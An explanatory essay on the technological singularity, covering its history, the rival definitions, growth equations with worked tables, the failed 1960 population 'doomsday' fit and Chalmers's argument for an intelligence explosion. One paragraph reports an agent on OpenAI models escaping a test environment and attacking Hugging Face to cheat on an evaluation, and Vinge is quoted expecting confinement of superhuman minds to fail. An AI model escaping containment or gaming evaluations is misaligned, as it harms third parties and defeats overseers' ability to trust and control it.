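# The technological singularity and the narrower claim of rapid AI progress

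## What do people mean by "the singularity"?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence improves itself at an accelerating rate until it causes a radical break in human history. The name comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having an ordinary finite value, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. In physics, the best-known singularities lie inside black holes, behind an event horizon, a boundary that light cannot escape. Writers on AI have used the term for both runaway growth and a point beyond which nobody can foresee the future, and they often combine the two.

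For most of its history, the idea circulated outside universities, in internet forums, popular books and privately run workshops. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called this academic neglect a shame. The idea has since become central to the AI industry. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) collected statements from that year in which Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all applied the word "singularity" to the present.

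Capability means which tasks an AI system can complete, and to what standard. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A quantity grows exponentially when it keeps doubling in the same length of time, called its doubling time. Exponential growth can be slow or fast. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of the idea, calculates that a quantity growing 2 percent a year needs almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years needs only twenty. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next.

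### The first statements

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about how technology and ways of living were changing ever faster. Without mentioning thinking machines, Ulam wrote that this acceleration seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on as people knew it.

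In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000. "Intelligence explosion" now means an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

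Chalmers credits the term "singularity" in its present sense to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who used it in a 1983 opinion article. Vinge popularized it ten years later with *Technological Singularity* (1993), a talk at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In it, he took von Neumann to be thinking of ordinary progress and disagreed with him: "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Vinge thought that without superhuman minds, people would get a glut of technical riches and never properly absorb it. He saw four routes to such minds: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain.

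Vinge expected a break by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running the same experiments at much higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals.

Vinge extrapolated from the steady improvement of computer hardware and wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how it might fail to happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it. The result would be a golden age, but also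 an end of progress.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He argues that progress compounds because each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, an argument known as accelerating returns. His main evidence is the trend in the price and power of computing. He told Science Friday that this trend forms an absolutely straight line over 81 years on a logarithmic graph, where equal steps upward mean equal multiplications, spanning relays, single transistors and integrated circuits.

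In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), which reprints his 2005 review, the economist John Quiggin says the key to Kurzweil's case is Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer chips doubles about every two years. Kurzweil's curve starts before computer chips existed, so his case does not depend on one technology, but the curve still tracks hardware. Chalmers objected in 2010 that the bottleneck was software, since no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

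Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity, which he understands as a merger of people with their machines, in 2045. According to the podcast network TWiT, he made the first forecast in 1999, and a conference of experts at Stanford the next year estimated that human-level AI would take a hundred years. Axios reports that Google's leaders signalled in August 2026 that human-level AI is within reach, which makes the experts' estimate look worse than his. In a lecture reported in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he said that human intelligence will "expand a millionfold" by 2045, "once we have fully merged with AI". He still held to both dates in September 2026, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report. His remarks that November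 in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) repeat that human thought will expand exponentially but give no date.

A millionfold gain is about twenty doublings, so steady exponential growth at one doubling a year would produce it in twenty years. Unlike Good's explosion, Kurzweil's singularity therefore doesn't require the doublings to come faster over time.

### Three claims under one word

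Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a theorist of AI and its risks, found differences of this kind throughout the literature. He sorted the people who used the word "singularity" into three schools and attributed to each a modest "core" claim and an ambitious "strong" one.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Proponents of the strong form claim that technology follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when particular inventions, including AI, will arrive.

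Vinge's school is called the event horizon. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that better brains will produce a future different in kind. Its strong claim is that the future after smarter-than-human minds appear is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be at least as smart as such a mind to know what it will do.

Good and Yudkowsky represent the intelligence explosion view. On this view, if technology can produce minds better than the best human ones, those minds can improve the technology, which can then produce still better minds. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The process ends in superintelligence, meaning minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten).

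The three core claims are compatible, and each lends the others some support, but the strong claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. The event-horizon school must object that nobody can predict a world run by such minds. The intelligence-explosion school must also object, because it expects the curve to bend upward once the researchers think at the speed of transistors.

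The event horizon and the intelligence explosion, the remaining pair, also conflict, though Yudkowsky does not work through how. The intelligence explosion is a prediction that smarter minds will quickly design still smarter ones until they reach physical limits. Anyone who believes that such minds are absolutely unpredictable has no grounds for expecting this. The conflict is the mildest of the three, since a believer in the explosion can treat its speed as predictable and nearly everything else about it as unpredictable.

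These disagreements affect what counts as evidence. If machines passed human ability around 2030 and computing then kept growing at its old exponential rate until 2045, Kurzweil would have been right and the strong claim of an intelligence explosion would have been wrong. A report that "the singularity is on schedule" is therefore unclear unless the speaker says which school's definition they are using.

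### Can anyone see past the event?

Vinge wrote that science fiction writers of his time felt "an opaque wall across the future". Even their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable much sooner than they once had. He said he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the singularity.

In the same essay, Vinge makes many predictions about the world after the singularity. He expects progress to be much faster, with the new minds creating still more intelligent ones on a shorter time scale. These minds will not be humanity's tools, and attempts to confine them will fail. There will still be uses for human-level automation, some of it as simple as signal processing. A very strong superhuman mind will probably consist of many competent parts working together. In the best case, people could live indefinitely, but only if their minds grew until they had little in common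 with their original selves. Vinge wrote that thinking about the nature of strong superhumanity gives the best available guesses about that world.

So Vinge, the supposed advocate of absolute unpredictability, did not keep to that position. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To predict its moves, you would have to play at its level. But a weak player who cannot predict the next move can still predict the probable winner. Knowing what a stronger mind is trying to achieve can be enough to forecast the outcome without the steps. Physical limits and competitive pressures also help, and Vinge's own forecasts rely heavily on the latter. However, everyone knew what Deep Blue was trying to do. If a superhuman machine's aims are unknown, the outcome may be as hard to predict as its moves.

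On a podcast in December 2026, Altman said that it is "hard to have a strong intuition" about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly. He declined to make a confident prediction even about 2029 (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). In the same conversation, he predicted the end of the common cold, a society much richer in every way except possibly measured GDP, and AI that can design space elevators.

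The event-horizon idea is plausible only as a claim of degree, that forecasts get worse when the main actors think better than the forecaster. That claim is too weak to define an event. Every generation has had a limit on how far ahead it could forecast, and Vinge complained that this limit had shrunk from millions of years to decades. The shrinking of that limit doesn't give a date on which the singularity occurs.

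### A definition in three parts

Yudkowsky objected to definitions of the singularity that came without an argument. An old list of frequently asked questions had defined it as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down, and he asked what would follow if such a moment arrived. Eden and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2012 collection of essays with a definition that states what a believer has to defend, and Thorstad adopts it. Under this definition, a singularity hypothesis is the claim that a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

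The quantity could be computing speed or economic output. In the version Thorstad examines, which traces back to Good, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, and recursive self-improvement drives it up.

"Accelerated growth" can refer to relative or absolute growth. Growth rates usually measure relative growth, the percentage change over a period, so going from 1 to 2 counts the same as going from 2 to 4. Absolute growth is the plain difference, so going from 1 to 2 counts the same as going from 2 to 3. An exponential curve accelerates only in the absolute sense, because it adds more each year but grows by a constant percentage. Thorstad notes that most authors who write about an intelligence explosion mean growth that is faster than exponential.

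The growth must last long enough to produce the discontinuity, which defenders of the hypothesis usually picture as a machine several orders of magnitude beyond the human level. Thorstad cites two writers who set the minimum at a hundred to a thousand times human intelligence. Chalmers requires a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If growth accelerated but slowed before such a machine existed, it would meet the first two parts of the definition but not the third.

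Together, these parts form the singularity hypothesis, which holds that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate for long enough to cause a break in human history. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is false, but his definition is close to what its defenders say. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense of "singularity", in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He accepts that known physics rules out the strict sense. He defends an intermediate sense, Good's intelligence explosion through recursive improvement, with or without infinities. Thorstad's version doesn't require infinities either.

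### Looser uses

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expects digital intelligence to keep growing at an increasing rate, and he calls the use of present AI tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". But he mostly drops the idea of a discontinuity. He writes that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that people get used to each wonder. Progress looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back, "but it's one smooth curve". He says the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways, though they probably will be in other important ways.

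That accurately describes an exponential, but it undercuts the essay's first sentence. An exponential curve has the same shape from every point once you rescale the axes, so no point on it can be an event horizon. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) draws the practical consequence that, on Altman's account, each new AI capability can pass for another sign that the transformation has arrived.

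People used "singularity" even more loosely in 2026. Hassabis closed a Google product event in May by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He later told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that in his interpretation the word "means the era that we're in". Used as a name for an era, the word implies nothing about growth, and whether the era marks a break in history is subjective.

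Musk began the year using the word in a sense close to its older meaning. In January, he said that humanity had entered the singularity, which he called "a point of no return", and that AI was growing exponentially (LaPresse, 2026). By early February, he was applying the word to a social network where AI agents talk to one another (Ma, 2026). In the summer, he wrote that AI "is already superhuman at many things" and that "We are in the Singularity". The first of these statements describes how capable AI is, not whether its growth is speeding up. His dates also warrant caution, since in 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as able as a person across the board, by 2025, and then moved the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026).

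Altman's statements are inconsistent if they describe the same event. In June 2025 he said the world was past the event horizon, in July 2026 that it was "in the singularity" and that December, by Sanders's account, that it was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders notes that the word has no threshold or set date, so there is no agreed way to show that any of the three statements is wrong.

Journalists and sceptics have offered their own definitions. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defines the singularity as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself, which includes the mechanism but leaves out its result. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, defines it as a turning point when AI drives change faster than people can keep up. His definition involves something like a discontinuity but doesn't specify a quantity.

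Altman's July remark came days after an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the singularity, because the AI had not set its own goals and could not sustain itself, and OpenAI could still shut it down. Jackson was probably right, but his criterion was independence from human control. An AI system could become independent without getting any smarter, and AI could in principle improve at an accelerating rate while doing exactly what people asked.

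There is less confusion about the mechanism, recursive self-improvement. Axios reported in August 2026 that the industry had yet to fully achieve it, since people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential", which is closer to a narrower claim that many people now make when they talk about "the singularity". This rapid-growth claim is that AI capability, on a stated measure, is rising fast and will keep doing so for a stated period. It does not require growth to keep speeding up or human history to be broken in two, and it can be true whether or not AI systems build their own successors.

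## Which kinds of growth reach a singularity, and which are only fast?

A measure of AI capability that is rising fast could be following any of several curves. On some of them it passes every finite level before a fixed date, and that is a singularity in the mathematical sense. On others it rises for ever, perhaps at an enormous rate, but has an ordinary finite value on every date. The simplest equation that covers both cases is

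dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the growing quantity, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a positive constant that scales that speed. The growth exponent p determines how strongly the speed depends on the current level of A. If p is 0, A grows at a constant speed. Doubling A doubles the speed if p is 1 and quadruples it if p is 2.

### Where the finite date comes from

With p = 1, the solution is A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level and e is about 2.718. This is exponential growth with a doubling time of 0.693/k, and A is finite on every date.

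When p = 2, 1/A is easier to follow than A. Dividing the equation by A² shows that 1/A falls at the constant rate k, so 1/A = 1/A₀ − kt. It therefore reaches zero at t = 1/(kA₀), when A has no finite value. Solving for A gives A = A₀/(1 − kA₀t), which is hyperbolic growth.

The table compares the two curves when both start at 1 and both begin by growing at 10 percent a year.

| Year | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
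|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no finite value |

The hyperbola's first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only ten years in total. After year 10 the formula gives negative numbers, which have no meaning here.

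Every exponent p above 1 produces a singularity at a finite time, t = 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1)). From the same start, the singularity comes after 20 years if p is 1.5, after 100 years if p is 1.1 and after 1,000 years if p is 1.01. If p is exactly 1, it never comes. An estimate of p slightly above 1 therefore tells us very little about when the curve would reach a singularity, or whether it would.

### Why the exponent might be above 1

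The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, shows how an exponent of 2 could arise. He assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed, V, by a fixed factor. While people add knowledge at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. When computers do the research instead, producing knowledge in proportion to their speed, the percentage growth rate of V becomes proportional to V, so dV/dt = V² and the curve is a hyperbola.

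In the version Moravec thought most realistic, people keep working and computers gradually overtake them, which gives dV/dt = V + V². While computing power, V, is small, the first term dominates and growth looks exponential, but the second term later takes over. Moravec considered his assumption about knowledge too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete, so he tried weaker ones. The singularity remained even when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge. When computing power grew in proportion to knowledge, growth was an ordinary exponential.

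Economists derive the same equation from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, the growth of technology depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ, which allows for duplicated work, and on the existing technology, A, raised to the power 1 − β, where β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. If the researchers are instead AI programs and A measures how efficiently they use computing power, better software means more researchers. With computing power held constant, the exponent becomes p = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that one set of central estimates puts r near 1.4.

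### A test for any growth law

Nothing guarantees that capability depends on itself through a simple power. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore replaces kA^p with an unspecified function f(A) and asks how long A takes to reach infinity. When A is growing at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes the time dA/f(A). Adding up the times for all the gains from the starting level upwards gives

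t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If the integral converges, meaning that the sum settles at a finite number, A reaches infinity at t*. If the sum grows without limit, there is no singularity. Ord also requires f(A) to be positive at every level, since otherwise growth would stop before A reached infinity. For the hyperbola in the table, f(A) is 0.1A² and the integral is exactly 10 years. For the exponential, the time to reach level A is 10 times the natural logarithm of A, which has no upper limit.

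Among powers of A, everything that grows faster than an exponential also has a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of powers. His counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate, log A, rises as A rises, so this is super-exponential growth. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which grows without bound as A increases, so A remains finite at every later time. The solution, A = A₀^(e^t), is doubly exponential, which means that the logarithm of A itself grows exponentially. Starting from 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four.

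Such an equation could describe a population of AI researchers. Suppose there are A of them, and each one's output is proportional to log A because they benefit a little from one another's findings. Their total output is then proportional to A log A.

Kurzweil preferred this form. According to Ord, he argued in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec that it was more plausible than any power above 1, because it avoids a vertical rise. He found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". A passage from *The Singularity Is Near* on The Kurzweil Library's website also describes growth rates that are extreme but finite. So Kurzweil did not expect a singularity in the mathematical sense. He also believed doubly exponential growth was already visible in the long-run data. This is hard to reconcile with his straight line for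 computing, because a double exponential would curve upwards on the same graph.

In this kind of equation, the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow. Squaring the logarithm, to get A(log A)², is enough to bring the singularity back. But because this range exists, a rising growth rate does not prove that a singularity is approaching. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If that pattern continued, A would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would rise more than a thousandfold in the first year but would never reach infinity.

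### Generation time

All the equations so far treat feedback as instantaneous. In practice, someone has to design a better system, build it and put it to work before it can contribute to the next one. Generation time is the time one such round takes.

Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) gave an early model in which the rounds get shorter. Ord retells it with simpler numbers. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems take over the research needed to keep this going. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run on computers twice as fast, so they do the same work in half the time and the second doubling takes one year. The third takes six months.

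| Doubling | Time it takes | Time left until year 4 | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 4 |
| 3 | 6 months | 6 months | 8 |
| 4 | 3 months | 3 months | 16 |
| 10 | 1.4 days | 1.4 days | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | about 1 million |

The doubling times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on add up to four years, so the model goes through infinitely many doublings by the end of year 4. In the last row, the AI researchers would have two minutes to design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers and move themselves onto it.

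In Solomonoff's own version, the size of the artificial research community depends on how much people spend on it. The cost of computing halves every four years at first, and every two years once that community is as large as the human one. He found that if a year's spending at the start would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at constant prices, the equations reach infinity in about four and a half years. With a hundredth of that spending, they take about 21 years. Any positive amount of spending leads to a singularity, because in his equations a large community grows in proportion to the square of its size.

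### Why a minimum generation time rules out singular growth

Continuous equations approximate growth well when each round is very short. When a microphone howls near a loudspeaker, for example, the sound builds up in steps too brief to hear. A round of AI development can last months or years, so a model of it has to account for the separate steps.

Suppose a loop runs once a year and adds A² to A each time. Starting from 1, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and it passes ten trillion in the sixth year. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², with the same feedback and starting value, reaches infinity after one year. The yearly loop never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

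Ord turns this into a theorem about loops whose rounds may differ in length. Let Tₙ be the duration of round n and let ΔAₙ be the amount that the round adds to A. Then A has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The durations T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
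- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity, so that A passes every finite level if the loop runs long enough.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, and their finite gains add up to a finite total. If the second fails, A stays below some ceiling however many rounds there are. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and by then A has passed every finite level.

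A minimum generation time means the first condition cannot be met. If no round can take less than a day, at most 365 fit into an ordinary year. A minimum of a microsecond would allow far more, but still a finite number. Larger gains per round cannot make up for this. In the yearly loop above, A's doubling time shrinks towards zero, but there is no singularity because each generation still takes a year. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous equations, where any fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on research prevents the blow-up and leaves doubly exponential growth.

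Ord uses two loops to show how sharp the first condition is. In the first loop, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over two units of time. This loop never reaches a singularity, because the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, grows without limit. In the second loop, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. This loop reaches a singularity after about 100.6 units of time, but A takes about 64 of those units to reach 100. Growth can therefore reach a singularity despite being slow for most of its course, while much faster growth may never reach one.

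Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could shrink towards zero. Some loops are very short. For example, an AI system may take only seconds to rewrite the software that surrounds it. But these loops improve only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and he expects their gains to run out quickly if the rest stays the same. Better methods for a model's main training run take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

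Solomonoff's example no longer reaches infinity if generation time has a floor. If the doublings get shorter as before but never take less than three months, they stop getting shorter after three years and nine months, when speed has risen 16-fold. At the end of year 4, when the original model reaches infinity, speed is 32 times its starting value. After that it grows 16-fold every year, which is very fast but exponential. Ord thinks AI could plausibly follow a similar course, in which progress begins at the pace of human research, accelerates as AI shortens the generation time, settles into a faster exponential and finally levels off.

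None of this refutes the singularity hypothesis, which does not require growth to become infinite. But the hypothesis then depends on how far generation times can fall and on whether the gain from each round increases.

### What an infinite value means

Almost no modellers expect a real quantity to become infinite. Solomonoff wrote that infinities of this kind in science usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations" near the infinity point. He thought the weakest part of his equations was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling exponentially, a decline that had so far required a series of radically new technologies. He forecast a finite gain, and considered it very likely that the artificial research community would become at least 100 times as large as the human one in about 11 years.

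Ord compares the case with physics, where a singularity in a model means that something the model leaves out must take over before that point. The model may still be useful, because a hyperbola that fails a few months before its infinite date may already have correctly described a rise of many orders of magnitude. The date t* is best read as a deadline by which the equation must stop being true. Some infinities are harmless exceptions that depend on the choice of scale, such as the infinite average time between failures of a machine that stops making mistakes.

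### The singularity of 13 November 2026

One model predicted a singularity on a date that has already passed. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958.

Demographers usually assumed that growth per head falls as a population becomes more crowded, because its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that this might not apply to a species whose members can communicate. People form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let growth per head rise with population. Their fit was

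N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In terms of the growth exponent, p is about 2.01, almost exactly the hyperbolic case in the first table. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, which in 2026 was a Friday. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was never a serious part of the result.

The curve fit the data well, with estimates typically differing from it by about 7 percent. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the data available in his time. They pointed out that they were extrapolating only 4 percent beyond their last observation. That was true in time, but in population they were extrapolating from about three billion people to infinity. The formula also fails when extended backward, since it puts the first human about 200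 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The next table compares the formula's mid-year values for three later years with the United Nations' estimates. The World Bank's figures in *Population, Total for World* differ from the UN's by less than 0.25% in each year.

| Year | Population, 1960 formula | Population, UN | Growth rate, 1960 formula | Growth rate, UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
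| 1975 | 3.62 billion | 4.07 billion | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.01 billion | 6.15 billion | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.84 billion | 15.5% | 0.9% |

In 1975 the world had more people than the formula predicted. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its doomsday. According to the fitted constants, the prediction overtook the actual population at about that time. For the middle of 2025 the formula gives 131 billion people, while the World Bank's figure for that year is 8.2 billion.

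The problem had started much earlier, in the growth rate, which peaked in 1963 at about 2.1 percent, according to the World Bank's *Population Growth for World*. The hyperbola required the rate to keep rising, and from about 1974 the actual rate was too low. Population had built up a lead over the hyperbola in the 1960s, which hid the shortfall for twenty years, so anyone comparing only the totals in 1990 would have thought the model was working well.

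The cause was a fall in births per woman, which the UN estimates averaged 5.3 in 1963 and 2.35 in 2020. Death rates also fell over that period, as the model assumed, but a larger and better connected population no longer had more children per head. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for families of "just a little above two children" to avert their doomsday, and the world average has since come close to that. The UN (2024) expects world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly.

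In *1960*, Alexander (2019) interprets this history as a broken feedback loop. More people had produced more technology, and more technology had produced more people, until the second effect stopped. He suggests that AI could repair the loop by turning money into researchers without waiting for people to be born. Recent models of AI research make the same assumption, with software in place of population. The failure of the 1960 fit does not show that these models are wrong, but that fit had matched two thousand years of data and still failed when one mechanism changed.

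### Why early data look alike

The usual alternative to endless growth is the logistic curve, or S-curve. Its equation is dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M), where M is a ceiling. While A is small compared with M, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As A approaches M, that term approaches zero and the curve flattens. Von Foerster and colleagues mention that the logistic curve fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

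The three curves in this table start at 1 and initially grow at 10 percent a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100, and the hyperbolic curve has an exponent of 1.1.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 20 | 7.08 | 7.39 | 9.31 |
| 40 | 36.5 | 54.6 | 165 |
| 80 | 97.0 | 2,981 | 9.8 million |
| 100 | 99.6 | 22,026 | no finite value |

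By year 10 the quantity has nearly tripled, yet the highest and lowest curves differ by only 6 percent, less than the typical error in the 1960 population fit. The growth rates are then 9.8, 10 and 11.1 percent. The logistic curve does not reach its steepest point until after year 45, so an observer would see yearly gains increase for more than four decades before the curve began to level off.

More precise measurements would distinguish these particular curves sooner. But without a strong assumption about the form of f, no finite run of data, however precise, can establish that a singularity is coming or rule it out. Whether the integral in Ord's test converges depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, so faster growth later can make up for slow growth over one range, and growth that starts fast can later slow.

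## What is the argument that machine intelligence would run away?

Since data alone can't settle the matter, people who expect an intelligence explosion rely on an argument about what a more intelligent designer could do. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put it in a few lines. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
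2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. Humans will design the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine can design one better than itself.
5. Each later machine can also design one better than itself.
6. So if every machine does what it can, machine intelligence will leave human intelligence far behind.

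Step 3 follows from the definition. Step 4, which Chalmers makes explicit, is also sound, because a machine that was designed by humans and can design a better machine than any human can must be able to design one better than itself. Step 5 is harder to justify. The second machine was designed by a machine, so being a better designer than humans doesn't guarantee that it can improve on itself. The step needs a general principle that a more intelligent designer can always create a more intelligent machine than a less intelligent designer could.

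Even with that principle, step 6 does not follow. A series of machines with intelligence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on would keep improving forever without reaching 2. Good's argument does not specify how large each improvement would be, though he thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He also assumed that somebody would build the first machine, which he believed would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both.

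### Chalmers's version

Chalmers rebuilt the argument in 2010 so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to choose a premise to reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which has to meet his human-and-mouse standard. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
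2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

The conclusion is that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, though Chalmers thinks "within years" would be reasonable for the last step. On the slower reading, all three premises could be true without progress fast enough to count as an intelligence explosion by today's standards.

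Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational: people might decide not to build AI+, governments might ban it, or an AI+ might see no benefit in creating a successor. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because the conclusion would be trivial if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence.

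He considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. But when he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because trying would only make it more likely that another country built it first.

Chalmers has two arguments for the equivalence premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, after Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that even if intelligence almost never evolves, any beings who ask how often it does will find that it evolved on their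 own planet.

The extension premise depends on the method people use to create AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if it is easy to improve and the improvements yield more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible. Brain simulation isn't clearly extendible either, since making a simulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. This is a problem for his argument because he relies mainly on simulation to support the first premise. He answers that simulated researchers on fast hardware would help find an extendible method. Machine learning, which produced today's leading systems, was already on his list of extendible methods, so this gap matters less now than in 2010.

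### What the proportionality thesis has to claim

The amplification premise contains Good's step from a better designer to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers supports the premise with his "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

To state this exactly, let G(x) be the intelligence of a system x, and let G′(x) be the intelligence of the best system that x is able to create. The argument then needs two things:

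- G′ is greater than G for human beings, so people can create something more intelligent than themselves.
- Whenever system a is more intelligent than system b, G′(a)/G′(b) is at least as large as G(a)/G(b).

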